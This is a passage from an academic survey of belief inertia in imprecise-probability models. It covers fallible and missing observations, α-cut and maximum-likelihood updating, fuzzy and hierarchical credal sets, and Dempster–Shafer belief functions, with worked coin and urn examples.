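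The thesis offers a more specific proposal, called quasi perfection, for two outcomes. It requires that, under each member of the set, the probability that the reports contain no mistakes, given the reports, be at least K times the probability that they contain some, where K is greater than 1. In the thesis's example, five of ten reports are heads, s = 2 and ε = 0.01. With K = 6.5, the requirement rules out only members with means below 0.0000083 or above 0.9999917, and the resulting interval differs from Walley's by less than 0.01 at either end. Piatti proves that, for any given record, the two intervals can be made arbitrarily close if the error rate is low enough.

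This works for small samples, but I doubt it can be a general solution. The members it excludes depend on the reports, so the agent can't say what her prior is until she has seen the data. It also requires her to believe that a record is free of mistakes, which becomes unreasonable as the record grows. After 100 reports, half of them heads, with ε = 0.01, every member of Walley's set with s = 2 gives a probability above 1/2 to at least one report being wrong, so none of them satisfies the condition and the agent is left with no prior.

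Benavoli and Zaffalon (2011), in *A discussion on learning and prior ignorance for sets of priors*, study a standard group of statistical models with one unknown parameter, and find that near-ignorance is compatible with learning from imperfect readings if that parameter can be any real number. Suppose an agent wants to estimate such a number from readings with normally distributed errors. The priors in her set can be normal distributions whose means range over all the real numbers, provided that those centred further out are also more spread out. Readings near 20 are so improbable if the true number is in the billions that updating moves even a prior centred there towards 20. The coin is different because there is a largest chance of heads, and L stays positive there. Rewriting the chance of heads as odds, which have no upper limit, would not help, because the probability of a reported tail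 never drops below ε.

Others have accepted the limit and required less of their models. Serafín Moral proposed a strong learning principle, which requires a model of ignorance to learn however the data relate to the unknown quantity. Mangili and Benavoli (2013), in *New Prior Near-ignorance Models on the Simplex*, note that this principle is incompatible with near-ignorance, and require only that their own models learn from categorical data without errors. This makes clear what such models can do, but it doesn't help someone whose camera sometimes misreads the coin.

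### When readings are missing

Ignorance about the observation process can also make credences imprecise, even for someone with a single exact prior. Suppose the camera never misreads a toss but sometimes fails to record one. It records 60 heads and 30 tails out of 100 tosses and misses the other ten.

Whether the agent can ignore the gaps depends on why they occurred, which Zaffalon (2014), in *Updating with incomplete observations*, calls the incompleteness mechanism. If the camera is equally likely to lose a head or a tail, she can ignore the gaps. The lost observations are then missing at random, a condition under which ordinary conditioning is correct. But the camera may lose only heads, because of the way that side reflects the light, and the agent may have no idea whether it does.

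De Cooman and Zaffalon (2004), in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, propose that an agent with missing data consider every way of filling it in, condition on each completed record, and take the lowest and highest results as her bounds. They developed this rule for classification, where one predicts something from a list of attributes. Suppose a patient's first test is positive and the second result is missing from the file. If the probability of illness would be 0.9 with a positive second result and 0.2 with a negative one, the rule gives 0.2 to 0.9. Someone who assumed that the result was missing at random would average the two, but that assumption would be wrong if a doctor had cancelled the second test because the patient was obviously well.

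Applied to the coin, the same idea means the missing tosses could be anything from all tails to all heads. The uniform prior is a single probability function, but it then gives an interval for the probability of heads, from 61/102 to 71/102, or 0.598 to 0.696. If a tenth of the tosses continue to go missing and the recorded frequencies stay the same, the interval approaches 0.6 to 0.7 and gets no narrower.

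This can be too cautious if the agent knows why some of the data are missing. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) therefore treats data known to be missing at random in the ordinary way and considers every possible completion only for the rest. Suppose a power cut unrelated to the results accounts for six of the missing tosses. Then only four need filling in, and the uniform prior gives 61/96 to 65/96, or 0.635 to 0.677.

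Missing readings widen the interval in Walley's model far less than fallible ones do. With s = 2, 90 perfect readings and ten unexplained gaps give an interval of 60/102 to 72/102, or 0.588 to 0.706. A full record of 100 readings, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, gives an interval of 0 to 1. The agent could narrow the first interval by finding out why the camera lost those tosses. A more accurate camera would narrow the second only if it made at least one kind of mistake impossible.

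## Discarding members that predicted badly

When a camera sometimes misreads a coin, the credal set members that block learning are the ones that predicted the camera's reports worst. In the earlier example, the camera reported 100 heads in a row. The uniform prior gave that record a probability of about 0.004, while a member that started with a credence of 10^−200 in heads gave it about 10^−200. Generalised conditioning keeps both members despite this difference.

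Cattaneo (2014), in *Unreliable Probabilities and Statistical Learning*, compares a credal set to a group of Bayesians who decide by unanimity and otherwise never interact. Suppose a coin is either fair or loaded, and a loaded coin lands on its favoured side with probability 3/4. One member gives equal probability to "fair" and "loaded towards heads", and another to "fair" and "loaded towards tails". After 77 heads in 100 tosses, the first has a credence of about 0.75 in heads on the next toss and the second about 0.50. The group's interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75, although the first member had given those tosses a probability 4.3 million times higher than the second had.

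Cattaneo argues that an agent should use this information, and that otherwise the full range from 0 to 1 is a strange model of ignorance, because it represents people who are certain of contradictory things. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that, for a broad class of models, generalised conditioning can't update without prior information, however strong the data. So an agent who wants to keep the full range and still learn must change the update rule.

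### How low a probability is too low

The simplest rule would discard every member whose probability for the evidence was below some fixed number, such as one in a million. This rule fails for long records, which are improbable on any hypothesis about a coin. Even if the coin is fair, each sequence of 20 tosses has a probability of less than one in a million, so after 20 tosses, half of them heads, the agent would have to discard all her beta priors.

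Maximum-likelihood updating instead compares the members with each other, keeps only those that assigned the evidence the highest probability, and conditions them on that evidence. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for it in 1993, and economists still develop the idea. Hill (2022) proposes a general rule that includes generalised conditioning and maximum-likelihood updating as special cases. Suleymanov (2025) models a decision maker who uses the maximum-likelihood principle to choose a new benchmark prior from a set of plausible ones.

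With the full range, this rule makes the agent learn far too quickly. The marbles in Rinard's urn are either all green (H1) or one-tenth green (H2). The member that assigns H1 probability 1 also gives the first green marble probability 1, and all the others give it less, so after one green draw the agent is certain of H1. For the coin, the member that best predicts h heads in n tosses is one that fixes the chance of heads at h/n, which is the limit of stronger and stronger beta priors. The agent's credence in heads therefore becomes exactly 0.5 both after one head and one tail and after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, although credal sets were supposed to distinguish these cases.

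Maximum-likelihood updating can also reverse an agent's attitude to ignorance. *Ambiguity aversion under maximum likelihood updating* describes a cautious bettor who judges each bet by the lowest expected value that any member of her set gives it. At first she prefers to bet on an urn whose contents she knows rather than one whose contents she doesn't. After balanced draws from the urns, she prefers the unknown urn, and is keener to bet on it than someone with a single prior.

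The α-cut is a compromise. It discards every member that assigned the evidence a probability less than α times the highest that any member assigned, where α is between 0 and 1, and then conditions the rest. Wilson proposed a similar rule in 2001. Cattaneo defined this version in *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), and Bradley recommended it as a remedy for inertia in *Learning by Ignoring the Most Wrong* (2022). For any given evidence, the result approaches that of generalised conditioning as α approaches 0.

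### Cutting on Rinard's urn

A member with credence x in H1 gives a green marble the probability 0.1 + 0.9x. The highest value is 1, so with α = 0.5 a member survives the first green marble if 0.1 + 0.9x is at least 0.5, which means that x is at least 4/9. Conditioning then takes the lowest survivor to

(4/9) / 0.5 = 8/9,

and the agent's credence in H1 runs from 0.889 to 1.

This is a large change for one marble. Someone who started with a credence of exactly 1/2 would reach 0.909. As Cattaneo explains, the α-cut amounts to adding an assumption to the prior and then conditioning in the usual way. Here the agent replaces her full range with one from 4/9 to 1, which she chose because the marble was green. She therefore uses the marble twice, first to select the members and then to update them.

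The result also depends on how she groups the evidence. If she treats two green marbles as one piece of evidence, a member assigns it probability 0.01 + 0.99x, and the lowest probability for H1 among the remaining members is 0.990. If she discards members after each marble, the second round removes none, because every member left after the first gave another green marble a probability of at least 0.9. The lowest probability for H1 is then 0.988. The grouping hardly matters when α = 0.5, but with a smaller α it can decide whether she learns at all. The table shows her lower probability for H1.

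| Green marbles | α = 0.5, whole record | α = 0.5, one at a time | α = 0.05, whole record | α = 0.05, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.988 | 0.808 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9990 | 0.9988 | 0.981 | 0 |

The last column stays at 0 forever. Every member gives a green marble a probability of at least 0.1, so a single marble never removes a member if α is below 0.1. The agent conditions all the members, and they fill the whole range again. She has full belief inertia, although the same α applied to the whole record would let her learn from the second marble.

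The coin is an even worse example. Suppose the agent starts with all the beta priors, sets α = 0.75 and cuts after every toss. If she sees a head and then a tail, her interval for heads on the next toss is 0.65 to 0.8125. If she sees the tail first, it is 0.1875 to 0.35. The intervals don't overlap, even though both follow one head and one tail and the order of the tosses is irrelevant according to every member. Cattaneo acknowledges that the order of the data can affect the result when an agent updates in steps.

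Bradley distinguishes this iterated version of the rule from one that returns to the original prior each time and discards members once, based on how well they predicted the total evidence. The second version gives 0.25 to 0.75 after one head and one tail in either order, which is much more sensible, but it never lets the agent discard a member permanently. After the head alone, her interval was 0.75 to 1, and she had discarded every member that treated the coin as close to fair. After the tail, those members are among the best predictors, so she has to restore them. She must therefore remember both the original prior and the whole record of tosses.

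### What the cut does for a coin

Applying the α-cut to the whole record removes the stubborn members that make the set of all beta priors inert. Beta(5990, 4010), whose credence in heads was still 0.59 after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, gives that record a probability about 80 million times lower than a fair coin does, so any reasonable α excludes it. Equally stubborn priors with means close to 0.5 survive, but they do no harm because their means are already near the observed frequency.

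The next table shows the agent's interval for heads on the next toss if she starts with all the beta priors and judges them on the whole record.

| α | After 1 head in 1 toss | After 200 heads in 200 | After 500 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.9986 to 1 | 0.488 to 0.512 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.997 to 1 | 0.481 to 0.519 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.989 to 1 | 0.466 to 0.534 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 to 1 | 0.977 to 1 | 0.452 to 0.548 |

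The ends of these intervals come from extremely strong priors, which behave like a fixed chance of heads. If that chance is x, the probability of 200 heads is x^200, which is at least 0.75 only if x is at least 0.9986.

Bradley observed that the width seems to shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so an interval ten times narrower needs a hundred times as many tosses. The width shrinks faster in Walley's model, roughly in proportion to 1/n, but the α-cut needs no limit on the strength of the priors.

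The α-cut also works with fallible observations. Cattaneo objects to generalised conditioning because tiny changes in a model can produce large changes in its conclusions. In one example, an agent uses Walley's model with s = 1, and nine trials produce seven reported successes. Under generalised conditioning, her lower probability for another success is 0.7 if the reports are certainly correct and 0 if there is any chance of error. Under the α-cut with α = 0.01, it is 0.701 for perfect reports, 0.704 for an error rate of 1 per cent and 0.727 for an error rate of 10 per cent. It rises with the error rate because errors pull the reported frequency towards one half, so the true frequency is probably higher than 7/9. Cattaneo proves that the α-cut never produces such jumps, as long as some member gave the evidence a positive probability.

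The rule also addresses a problem other than inertia. In an example due to Wilson, a coin is either fair or has some unknown chance of heads between 0.1 and 0.6, and every member gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. Then 100 tosses produce only 20 heads. The coin now seems very unlikely to be fair, but generalised conditioning gives that hypothesis a probability interval from 0.000000004 to 0.999999. The upper end comes from a member that had put the unknown chance at 0.6, which predicts 20 heads even worse than a fair coin does. Under the rule with α = 0.5, the upper end falls to less than one in a hundred million.

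Universal generalisations remain difficult to learn. After n heads in n tosses, the lower probability that the next N tosses will all land heads is α^(N/n). With α = 0.5 and 1,000 heads, that lower probability is 0.5 for the next thousand tosses and practically 0 for the next million. The interval for "every future toss will land heads" is still 0 to 1. The agent is at least undecided about the generalisation, whereas every prior in Walley's model gives it probability 0.

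### The fully vacuous prior still cannot learn

According to Cattaneo, a huge advantage of the α-cut is that statisticians can start from a vacuous prior and still reach useful conclusions. They can do this if the prior is vacuous about a quantity such as the chance of heads, and every member agrees on how probable the data would be for each value of that quantity. Rinard's urn meets this condition.

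This does not hold for the set of all probability functions over sequences of tosses. For any record of a thousand tosses and any r between 0 and 1, the set contains a function that gives that exact record probability 1 and heads on the next toss probability r. These functions predicted the record perfectly, so none of them is discarded, even under maximum-likelihood updating. The agent's interval for heads on the next toss is therefore still 0 to 1.

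Whatever probability a member gave the record, other members gave it the same probability but disagree about what comes next, so comparing past predictions cannot separate them. Excluding functions that were certain of the record would not change this. Discarding poor predictors therefore helps only if the agent also assumes exchangeability, or something else that connects past tosses to future ones. The α-cut replaces the limit on prior strength but not this assumption.

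### The betting games

In *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (2025), Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues tested updating rules in a simulated betting game. In each game, a player saw four new tosses of a coin and could then bet on the next one or abstain. A ticket on heads cost δ and paid 1, and a ticket on tails cost 1 − δ. The computer picked δ at random between 0 and 1. Each test consisted of 1,000 games with the same coin, and players remembered all earlier tosses. The coins' chances of landing heads were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

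One player, Stan, had the uniform prior and maximised expected payoff. Two others had a credal set running from Beta(1, 99) to Beta(99, 1), so their initial interval for heads was 0.01 to 0.99. One updated by generalised conditioning and the other used a version of the α-cut with α = 0.75. Since a credal set usually gives a range of expected payoffs, both followed an "Optimist" rule, which values a bet at three quarters of its highest expected payoff plus one quarter of its lowest.

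The α-cut player did no better than the standard imprecise player. Both did about as well as Stan when the coin was not too biased, but worse when its chance of heads was 0.1 or 0.9. A variant that used only the interval for whichever side had landed more often matched Stan on the most biased coins but did worse on the other three. Peden and colleagues conclude that the α-cut does not avoid what they call the ambiguity dilemma, in which representing ignorance better leads to worse bets.

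To illustrate the problem, suppose a player has seen 8 heads in 9 tosses and must pay 0.7 for a ticket on heads or 0.3 for one on tails. Stan's credence in heads is 0.818, so he bets on heads. The standard imprecise player's interval is 0.083 to 0.982, and under the Optimist rule he bets on tails because that ticket is so cheap. The α-cut player also bets on tails, with an interval of 0.736 to 0.982 for heads and 0.688 to 0.917 for tails.

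No credal set could have both of these intervals, because if every member gives heads at least 0.736, none can give tails more than 0.264. The paper's main text follows Cattaneo in describing the α-cut as a cut on the probability that members gave to the evidence, but the appendix that specifies the player uses a different rule. After ordinary conditioning, this rule takes the highest credence in heads on the next toss and raises the lower limit to 0.75 times that number if the limit was lower. It then does the same separately for tails. The rule therefore compares the members' forecasts for the next toss. Cattaneo's and Bradley's definitions instead compare how well members predicted the tosses already seen, and they leave a single credal set.

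The difference changes the bet in the paper's example. Applying Cattaneo's definition to the whole record, with the same α and the beta priors of strength 100 between the two extremes, gives an interval of 0.795 to 0.945 for heads and 0.055 to 0.205 for tails. Under the Optimist rule, the heads ticket is then worth 0.91 and the tails ticket 0.17, so this player bets on heads, as Stan does. One example can't show how such a player would perform over thousands of games. But the simulations did not test the rule Cattaneo and Bradley proposed, so they are not evidence that it performs badly.

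### Objections to the α-cut

Peden and colleagues also make three objections that do not depend on the simulations. The first concerns a coin that always lands heads. If the player starts with the full range and α is 0.75, her interval after one head is 0.75 to 1. It is still 0.75 to 1 after 200 heads, because the upper limit can't rise above 1 and the lower limit is always three quarters of the upper limit. Peden and colleagues call this local inertia, and it would be a serious defect in a rule meant to cure inertia.

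Cutting on the whole record avoids this defect, since after 200 heads it leaves only the range from 0.9986 to 1. But a player who cuts after every toss does get stuck. Her first cut removes the priors whose means are below 0.75. The remaining priors all give each further head a probability of at least 0.75, so she never discards another, and the strongest of them hardly move. The objection is therefore another reason for her to judge members on the whole record.

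The narrower starting set used in the simulations gives a similar result under the paper's rule. After 293 heads, the lower limit has risen only to 0.748. Under Cattaneo's definition, the priors of strength 100 give an interval of 0.934 to 0.9975 if the player discards priors after every toss, and 0.9969 to 0.9975 if she judges them on all the tosses together.

The objection about a single toss is more successful. If a coin lands heads once and α is 0.75, Cattaneo's definition makes a player with the simulations' starting set discard every prior that gave heads a probability below about 0.74. This includes Beta(70, 30), which gave heads a probability of 0.7. Peden and colleagues think that nobody should reject a probability function because of evidence to which it gave a probability above 0.5, and that one toss can't show that a coin is unfair. Discarded priors can return later, but until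 they do, the player's interval excludes 0.5.

Choosing α = 0.5 or less avoids this result for a coin. With more outcomes, α must be smaller. To keep a uniform prior, it must be at most 1/6 for one roll of a die and at most 1/N for one draw from a lottery with N tickets. Peden and colleagues reply that adjusting α conflicts with Bradley's idea that α expresses an agent's taste for epistemic risk, and that it slows learning. The first point is fair, but learning slows only modestly if the agent uses the whole record. The number of observations needed for an interval of a given width is proportional to the logarithm of 1/α. Compared with α = 0.75, the agent needs about 8 times as many observations when α is 0.1 and about 48 times as many when α is one in a million.

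The third objection is that the α-cut can lead to a sure loss within a single game. Suppose the player has seen 3 heads in 4 tosses and can buy separate tickets on heads and tails for 0.6 each. Under the paper's rule, her interval is 0.736 to 0.981 for heads and 0.721 to 0.962 for tails. Both lower limits exceed the price, so she buys both tickets and pays 1.2 for a certain return of 1. (The paper's calculation for the tails ticket uses payoffs that correspond to a price of 0.4, but she would buy it at 0.6 too.)

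This does not happen under Cattaneo's definition. The surviving members all belong to one set, so the lower probabilities of heads and tails can't add up to more than 1. With the same priors and the whole record, the intervals are 0.571 to 0.880 for heads and 0.120 to 0.429 for tails, and the Optimist rule recommends only the heads ticket. The standard player is worse off here. The Optimist rule values her two tickets at 0.745 and 0.726, so if she considers them separately she also buys both. Peden and colleagues are right that their version of the α-cut would lose money even with a more cautious decision rule, but that is because it gives heads and tails separate credal sets, which neither Cattaneo nor Bradley does.

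### Losing money over time

The α-cut has a problem with sequences of bets, which Bradley illustrates with an example from Cattaneo. Lotteries A and B each have a hundred tickets. Lottery A is fair, but the agent knows nothing about the chances of B's tickets. Someone will toss a fair coin, draw a ticket from A if heads and from B if tails, and announce only the ticket's number.

Before the toss, every member gives heads a probability of 1/2, so the agent will pay up to 0.5 for a ticket on heads. Suppose the announcement is number 37. A member that gave 37 a probability of p in lottery B had given this announcement a probability of

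(0.01 + p) / 2.

The highest value is 0.505, at p = 1. With α = 0.5, the agent keeps only members with p of at least 0.495. The probability of heads is now 0.01/(0.01 + p), which is at most 0.0198, so she will pay up to 0.98 for a ticket on tails. If she pays that much, she will have spent about 1.48 on two tickets that together return exactly 1.

Any other number would have had the same effect. She therefore knew before the toss that she would soon be at least 98 per cent confident of tails, yet she was willing to bet on heads at even odds. Generalised conditioning avoids the loss by giving a much less informative interval. After the announcement, the interval for heads runs from 0.0099 to 1, so the agent will pay nothing for a ticket on tails.

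With n tickets, the α-cut agent loses money in this way whenever α is above 2/(n + 1). Bradley gives a slightly stricter safe limit of 1/n, so one of his replies is to choose a small α. He does not know whether there is always a value that prevents a sure loss, but guesses that there is when the number of possible outcomes is finite. Peden and colleagues object that a small α again slows learning.

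Another reply is to accept some incoherence in return for learning. Bradley suggests studying how incoherent the rule is, since agents can violate coherence to different degrees. He also reports that generalised conditioning is the most informative coherent way to update. Any rule that regularly gives narrower intervals must therefore give up coherence between earlier and later beliefs, which is a strong reason to accept some incoherence. Cattaneo likewise says that this kind of coherence is incompatible with successful use of vacuous priors, so it would be unreasonable to expect an α-cut, or any other rule, to provide both.

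Bradley also replies that an agent who finds each bet acceptable on its own need not accept the whole sequence. When someone offers her the ticket on tails, she can decline because she has already bought one on heads. Peden and colleagues point out that she must then remember her earlier bets, whereas someone with a single prior who conditions in the usual way is safe even if she forgets them. They add that an agent who cares about her past choices could include them in her preferences, and that Peter Hammond's arguments then lead back towards standard Bayesianism. They prefer Calibration, which derives its intervals from confidence intervals, though they concede that it also allows sure losses over time.

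The memory requirement adds less of a burden than it seems to, because an agent who judges members on the whole record must already remember all her evidence. For the lotteries, she could also follow Bradley's advice and choose α = 0.01. The two tickets would then cause no sure loss, and with the same α, her credence in heads after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses would range from 0.452 to 0.548.

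## Weighted sets, belief functions and observed frequencies

The α-cut treats all remaining members alike. Some philosophers prefer to keep every member and grade them. In 1982 Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin gave each probability function a degree of epistemic reliability, which depends on how much information backs it. A decision-maker sets a minimum degree, according to her attitude to risk, and considers only the functions that reach it. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, notes that on their account the stakes also affect how wide an interval she uses, presumably because a cautious person wants a wider one when she has more to lose.

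Brian Hill and Richard Bradley (not the Bradley who recommended the α-cut) have developed a similar idea called confidence rankings. A person has a series of credal sets, each contained in the next. Fewer claims hold throughout the larger sets, but she is more confident in those that do. She uses a larger set when more is at stake in a bet.

With the coin, she could rank the beta priors by strength. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, her interval for heads is 0.495 to 0.505 if she consults only the priors of strength up to 10, but 0.25 to 0.75 if she includes those of strength up to 1,000. If the largest set has no limit on strength, its interval is still 0 to 1. She has learned enough for a small bet, but the tosses don't help her once the stakes are high enough for her to consult the largest set. She would be worse off if she ranked the priors by how close their means are to 0.5 and allowed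 every strength at every level, because by Vallinder's theorem none of her intervals could ever narrow.

### Degrees of membership

Lyon's version is a fuzzy credal set, in which each probability function has a degree of membership between 0 and 1. When evidence arrives, the agent conditions each function on it, and the function keeps its degree. The range of probabilities for a proposition may stay the same, but the degrees are now attached to different probabilities.

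Rinard's urn is either all green or one-tenth green. Suppose a member that starts with credence x in "all green" has degree of membership 4x(1 − x), which is 1 at x = 1/2 and falls towards 0 at either end. Before any draws, the values with a degree of at least 1/2 run from 0.146 to 0.854. After three green marbles, they run from 0.994 to 0.9998, and the degree of the value 1/2 has dropped from 1 to 0.004. Every number strictly between 0 and 1 still belongs to some degree, so the set's range is unchanged. Lyon argues that it would be odd to call this a failure to learn, because the agent's credence is the whole fuzzy set and not just its range.

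This also answers Rinard's complaint that one would have to name the lowest number with any degree of membership, since there need be no such number above 0. But someone with no evidence about the urn seems to have no reason to favour any value, so the natural choice is to give them all the same degree. Conditioning then replaces each value with another of the same degree, so nothing changes. Lyon acknowledges this, and also that any set of degrees that does allow learning will be somewhat arbitrary.

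He goes further and claims that no conditioning can move a uniform fuzzy credence. This is right for the urn but not for the coin. For the coin, we can take all the beta priors and give each prior of strength s the degree 2/(2 + s), whatever its mean. The degree of a value is then the highest degree of any prior that gives heads that value, or the limit if there is no highest. Before any tosses, every value strictly between 0 and 1 has degree 1, because arbitrarily weak priors start there. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the degrees are very uneven.

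| Credence in heads | Degree before the tosses | Degree after 500 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.501 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.0005 |

Only a prior stronger than 4,000 can still give heads a probability of 0.9, and such priors have very low degrees. Only priors with a strength of at most 2 have a degree of at least 1/2, so at that level the agent has the interval from Walley's model with s = 2. She has replaced a sharp limit on strength with a gradual one, but she still has to choose how fast the degrees fall. If the degrees depended only on the priors' means, the tosses would not change the curve, since there would be priors near every value that were too strong for the tosses to move noticeably.

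Lyon's own, more drastic solution assumes that a credence should match the character of the evidence, and infers that someone with no evidence about a proposition should have no credence in it at all. The problem of learning from a credence that spans 0 to 1 then never arises. But once the agent with the urn draws a green marble, she needs some credence in "all green", and if she cannot get it by updating an earlier one, she needs another rule for forming it. Lyon says he is not sure whether there is anything complete and coherent to say about how a credence should match the character of the evidence, so his solution leaves open how she should respond to her first piece of evidence.

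He does have some evidence that intervals leave out part of the structure of people's opinions. He asked 350 people thirty questions about future events, such as whether Egypt would release certain journalists by a given date, and collected a lower probability, an upper probability and a best guess for each. Giving more weight to the best guesses of people with narrow intervals reduced the error, measured by the Brier score, by 7.6 per cent compared with a plain average. Using the midpoints of the intervals instead of the best guesses reduced it by only 4.8 per cent, so the best guesses contained information that the endpoints did not. But most of these people presumably had some evidence about the events, so the experiment provides little evidence about how to represent complete ignorance.

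### A prior over the priors

Lyon insists that his degrees are not probabilities. Treating them as probabilities gives a hierarchical Bayesian model, in which the agent assigns a probability to each member of the set and updates these weights as well as the members themselves. A member's new weight is proportional to its old weight multiplied by the probability it gave to the evidence. Peden and colleagues list Daniel Lassiter's work among recent efforts to distinguish between members in this general way.

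Suppose the agent gives weight 1/2 to the uniform prior and 1/2 to Beta(5990, 4010), the stubborn prior that still gives heads 0.59 after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. Her overall credence in heads starts at about 0.55. The uniform prior gives the result of those tosses a probability 3.2 million times as high as the stubborn prior does. After she updates, the two members give heads 0.5 and 0.59, but the stubborn one has almost no weight, so her overall credence is 0.5 to six decimal places.

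This is ordinary conditioning on a single prior. If the members are p₁ and p₂ and their weights are w₁ and w₂, the agent's overall probability for X is w₁p₁(X) + w₂p₂(X), which is itself a probability function. Conditioning it on E gives

(w₁p₁(X and E) + w₂p₂(X and E)) / (w₁p₁(E) + w₂p₂(E)),

which is also what she gets by updating the weights and the members separately. So a common objection to weighted sets, that they are a precise prior one level up, is literally true of this model. The weights can be stubborn too. Had the uniform prior started with a weight of one in a billion, her credence in heads after the thousand tosses would be 0.5897.

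Defenders of hierarchical models accept the charge because they think a single prior is good enough. In their view, the imprecision that credal sets were supposed to represent is a person's uncertainty about a coin's chance of heads. They reply that someone who refuses to make the arbitrary choice of a prior will never learn anything, and that natural selection has presumably given people serviceable priors anyway. This is a sensible account of how people manage to learn, but it abandons the goal of representing ignorance without taking a position.

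Weighting the members therefore restores learning only if the agent makes a substantive choice. If the weights respond to evidence as probabilities do, she has a single prior. If each member's weight stays fixed, she has to give less weight at the start to members that change little in response to evidence, even though she has no evidence against them yet.

### Belief without a distribution

In *Respecting evidence*, Smith (2022) argues that defenders of credal sets never explained why ignorance should involve probability functions at all. He prefers the belief functions developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. As in the standard model, an agent has one unit of belief to distribute, but she can assign part of it to a group of possibilities without dividing that part among them. The amount she assigns directly to a group is its mass. Her degree of belief in a proposition is the total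 mass on that proposition and on any others that entail it.

In Smith's example, a detective has six suspects, three of them women. A witness reports that a woman left the building. If the detective trusts the report to degree 0.7, he assigns a mass of 0.7 to the three women as a group and the remaining 0.3 to all six suspects as a group. His belief that a woman did it is then 0.7, but his belief that Alice did it is 0, because no evidence points to her specifically. With a probability function, he would have had to divide the 0.7 among the women. If he had no evidence at all, he would assign the whole mass of 1 to the six suspects as a group and believe nothing about who did it. Smith compares this state to having no money, which is not complicated, and sees nothing vague about it.

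A belief function also gives each proposition an upper limit, which is 1 minus the belief in its negation. An ignorant agent's limits for any open question are therefore 0 and 1, the same as with a vacuous prior, but she can learn because she updates by Dempster's rule of combination. To combine two bodies of evidence, she multiplies each mass from the first by each mass from the second and assigns the product to the possibilities that the two groups have in common. If they have none in common, she discards the product. After doing this for every pair, she scales up the remaining masses so that they total 1.

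Smith applies this to a case from Roger White. A test tube contains chemical X or chemical Y, and nobody has any evidence about which. A test that is right 90 per cent of the time reports X. Under generalised conditioning, a credence of 0 to 1 in X would not change. Smith instead assigns 0.9 to X and 0.1 to "X or Y" after the report, so the agent's belief in X rises from 0 to 0.9. If a second, independent test agrees, it rises to 0.99. If the second test reports Y, her beliefs in X and in Y are both 0.474, and 0.053 remains uncommitted.

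Smith's masses are questionable because if the test is wrong when it reports X, the tube contains Y, so the 0.1 should arguably go to Y and not to "X or Y". After one report of X, the lower and upper bounds on the agent's belief in X are then both 0.9, and after two reports they are both 0.988. Someone who began by giving each chemical a probability of 1/2 would get the same numbers. The agent has no prior over the chemicals, but she must decide how to turn evidence into masses, and in this case one reasonable decision is equivalent to adopting the principle of indifference.

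Smith does not think this framework conflicts with ordinary statistics. He allows that observed frequencies can warrant ordinary probabilities, so 500 heads in 1,000 tosses would suggest a mass of 1/2 on heads and 1/2 on tails. But one head in two tosses would suggest the same masses. The agent therefore needs a rule for how much mass to leave uncommitted after only a few tosses.

Dempster supplied one in the 1960s. He assumed that each toss has a hidden random number between 0 and 1, and that the coin lands heads if this number is no greater than the coin's chance of heads. If 500 of 1,000 tosses landed heads, the chance of heads must lie between the 500th and 501st smallest hidden numbers. On average these are 500/1,001 and 501/1,001, so the agent's limits for heads on the next toss are 0.4995 and 0.5005, exactly as in Walley's model with s = 1. She needs no prior over the coin's chances,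 but she must assume that the hidden numbers are still just as random once she has seen how the tosses landed. Someone with a definite opinion about the coin would have no reason to grant this.

### The price of Dempster's rule

In *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, the statisticians Ruobin Gong and Xiao-Li Meng compare Dempster's rule with generalised conditioning. They prove that if the interval for a proposition A is 0 to 1, generalised conditioning leaves it there whenever the evidence E has a lower probability above 0. To see why, suppose every member gives E a probability of at least c. Then

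p(A given E) = p(A and E) / p(E) ≤ p(A) / c.

The set has members whose prior probabilities for A are arbitrarily close to 0, so it also has members whose updated probabilities are arbitrarily close to 0. The same reasoning about not-A keeps the upper end at 1.

This proof applies to Rinard's urn, where c can be 0.1, and to the camera that misreads one toss in a hundred, where c can be 0.01. It does not apply to Walley's model with perfect observations, because no c above 0 works for all the model's members.

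Dempster's rule can narrow such an interval. For Rinard's urn, the agent can assign mass 0.1 to "the marble is green whichever hypothesis is true" and 0.9 to "the marble is green only if the urn is all green". After she draws a green marble, the 0.9 supports "all green" and the 0.1 supports neither hypothesis, so her interval for "all green" is 0.9 to 1. After three green marbles it is 0.999 to 1. Someone who started with a credence of 1/2 would have a credence of 0.909 after one green marble and 0.999 after three.

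But the rule allows a sure loss, which Gong and Meng show with an old puzzle about three prisoners. One of prisoners A, B and C, picked at random, will be paroled and the other two will die, and a guard knows which. A asks him to name one of the others who will die, and he truthfully answers "B". If A is the one to be paroled, the guard could have named either B or C, and nobody knows which he would have preferred. A's chance of living is now 1/2 if the guard would certainly have named B in that case, and 0 if he would certainly have named C. Generalised conditioning therefore gives an interval of 0 to 1/2, although A's chance was exactly 1/3 at the start.

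Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2, and it would have given 1/2 if the guard had named C. So A knows in advance that he will be more hopeful after hearing either answer. Before asking, he will pay up to 2/3 for a ticket that returns 1 if he dies. Afterwards, he will pay up to 1/2 for one that returns 1 if he lives. At these prices, he spends 7/6 on two tickets that together return exactly 1. He implicitly assumes that, if A is to live, the guard was certain to name B when the answer is "B" and certain to name C when it is "C", and these assumptions can't both be true.

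Gong and Meng also consider the geometric rule, which does worst. Under this rule, A should give up hope in the puzzle whatever the guard answers, which is another sure loss, and the rule cannot narrow an interval of 0 to 1 either. They observe that avoiding sure loss and learning from complete ignorance both look like basic requirements, yet none of the three rules meets both. According to *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, a sure loss is unacceptable if the intervals are betting prices, as Walley thought, but may be tolerable if they are only estimates of some unknown probability.

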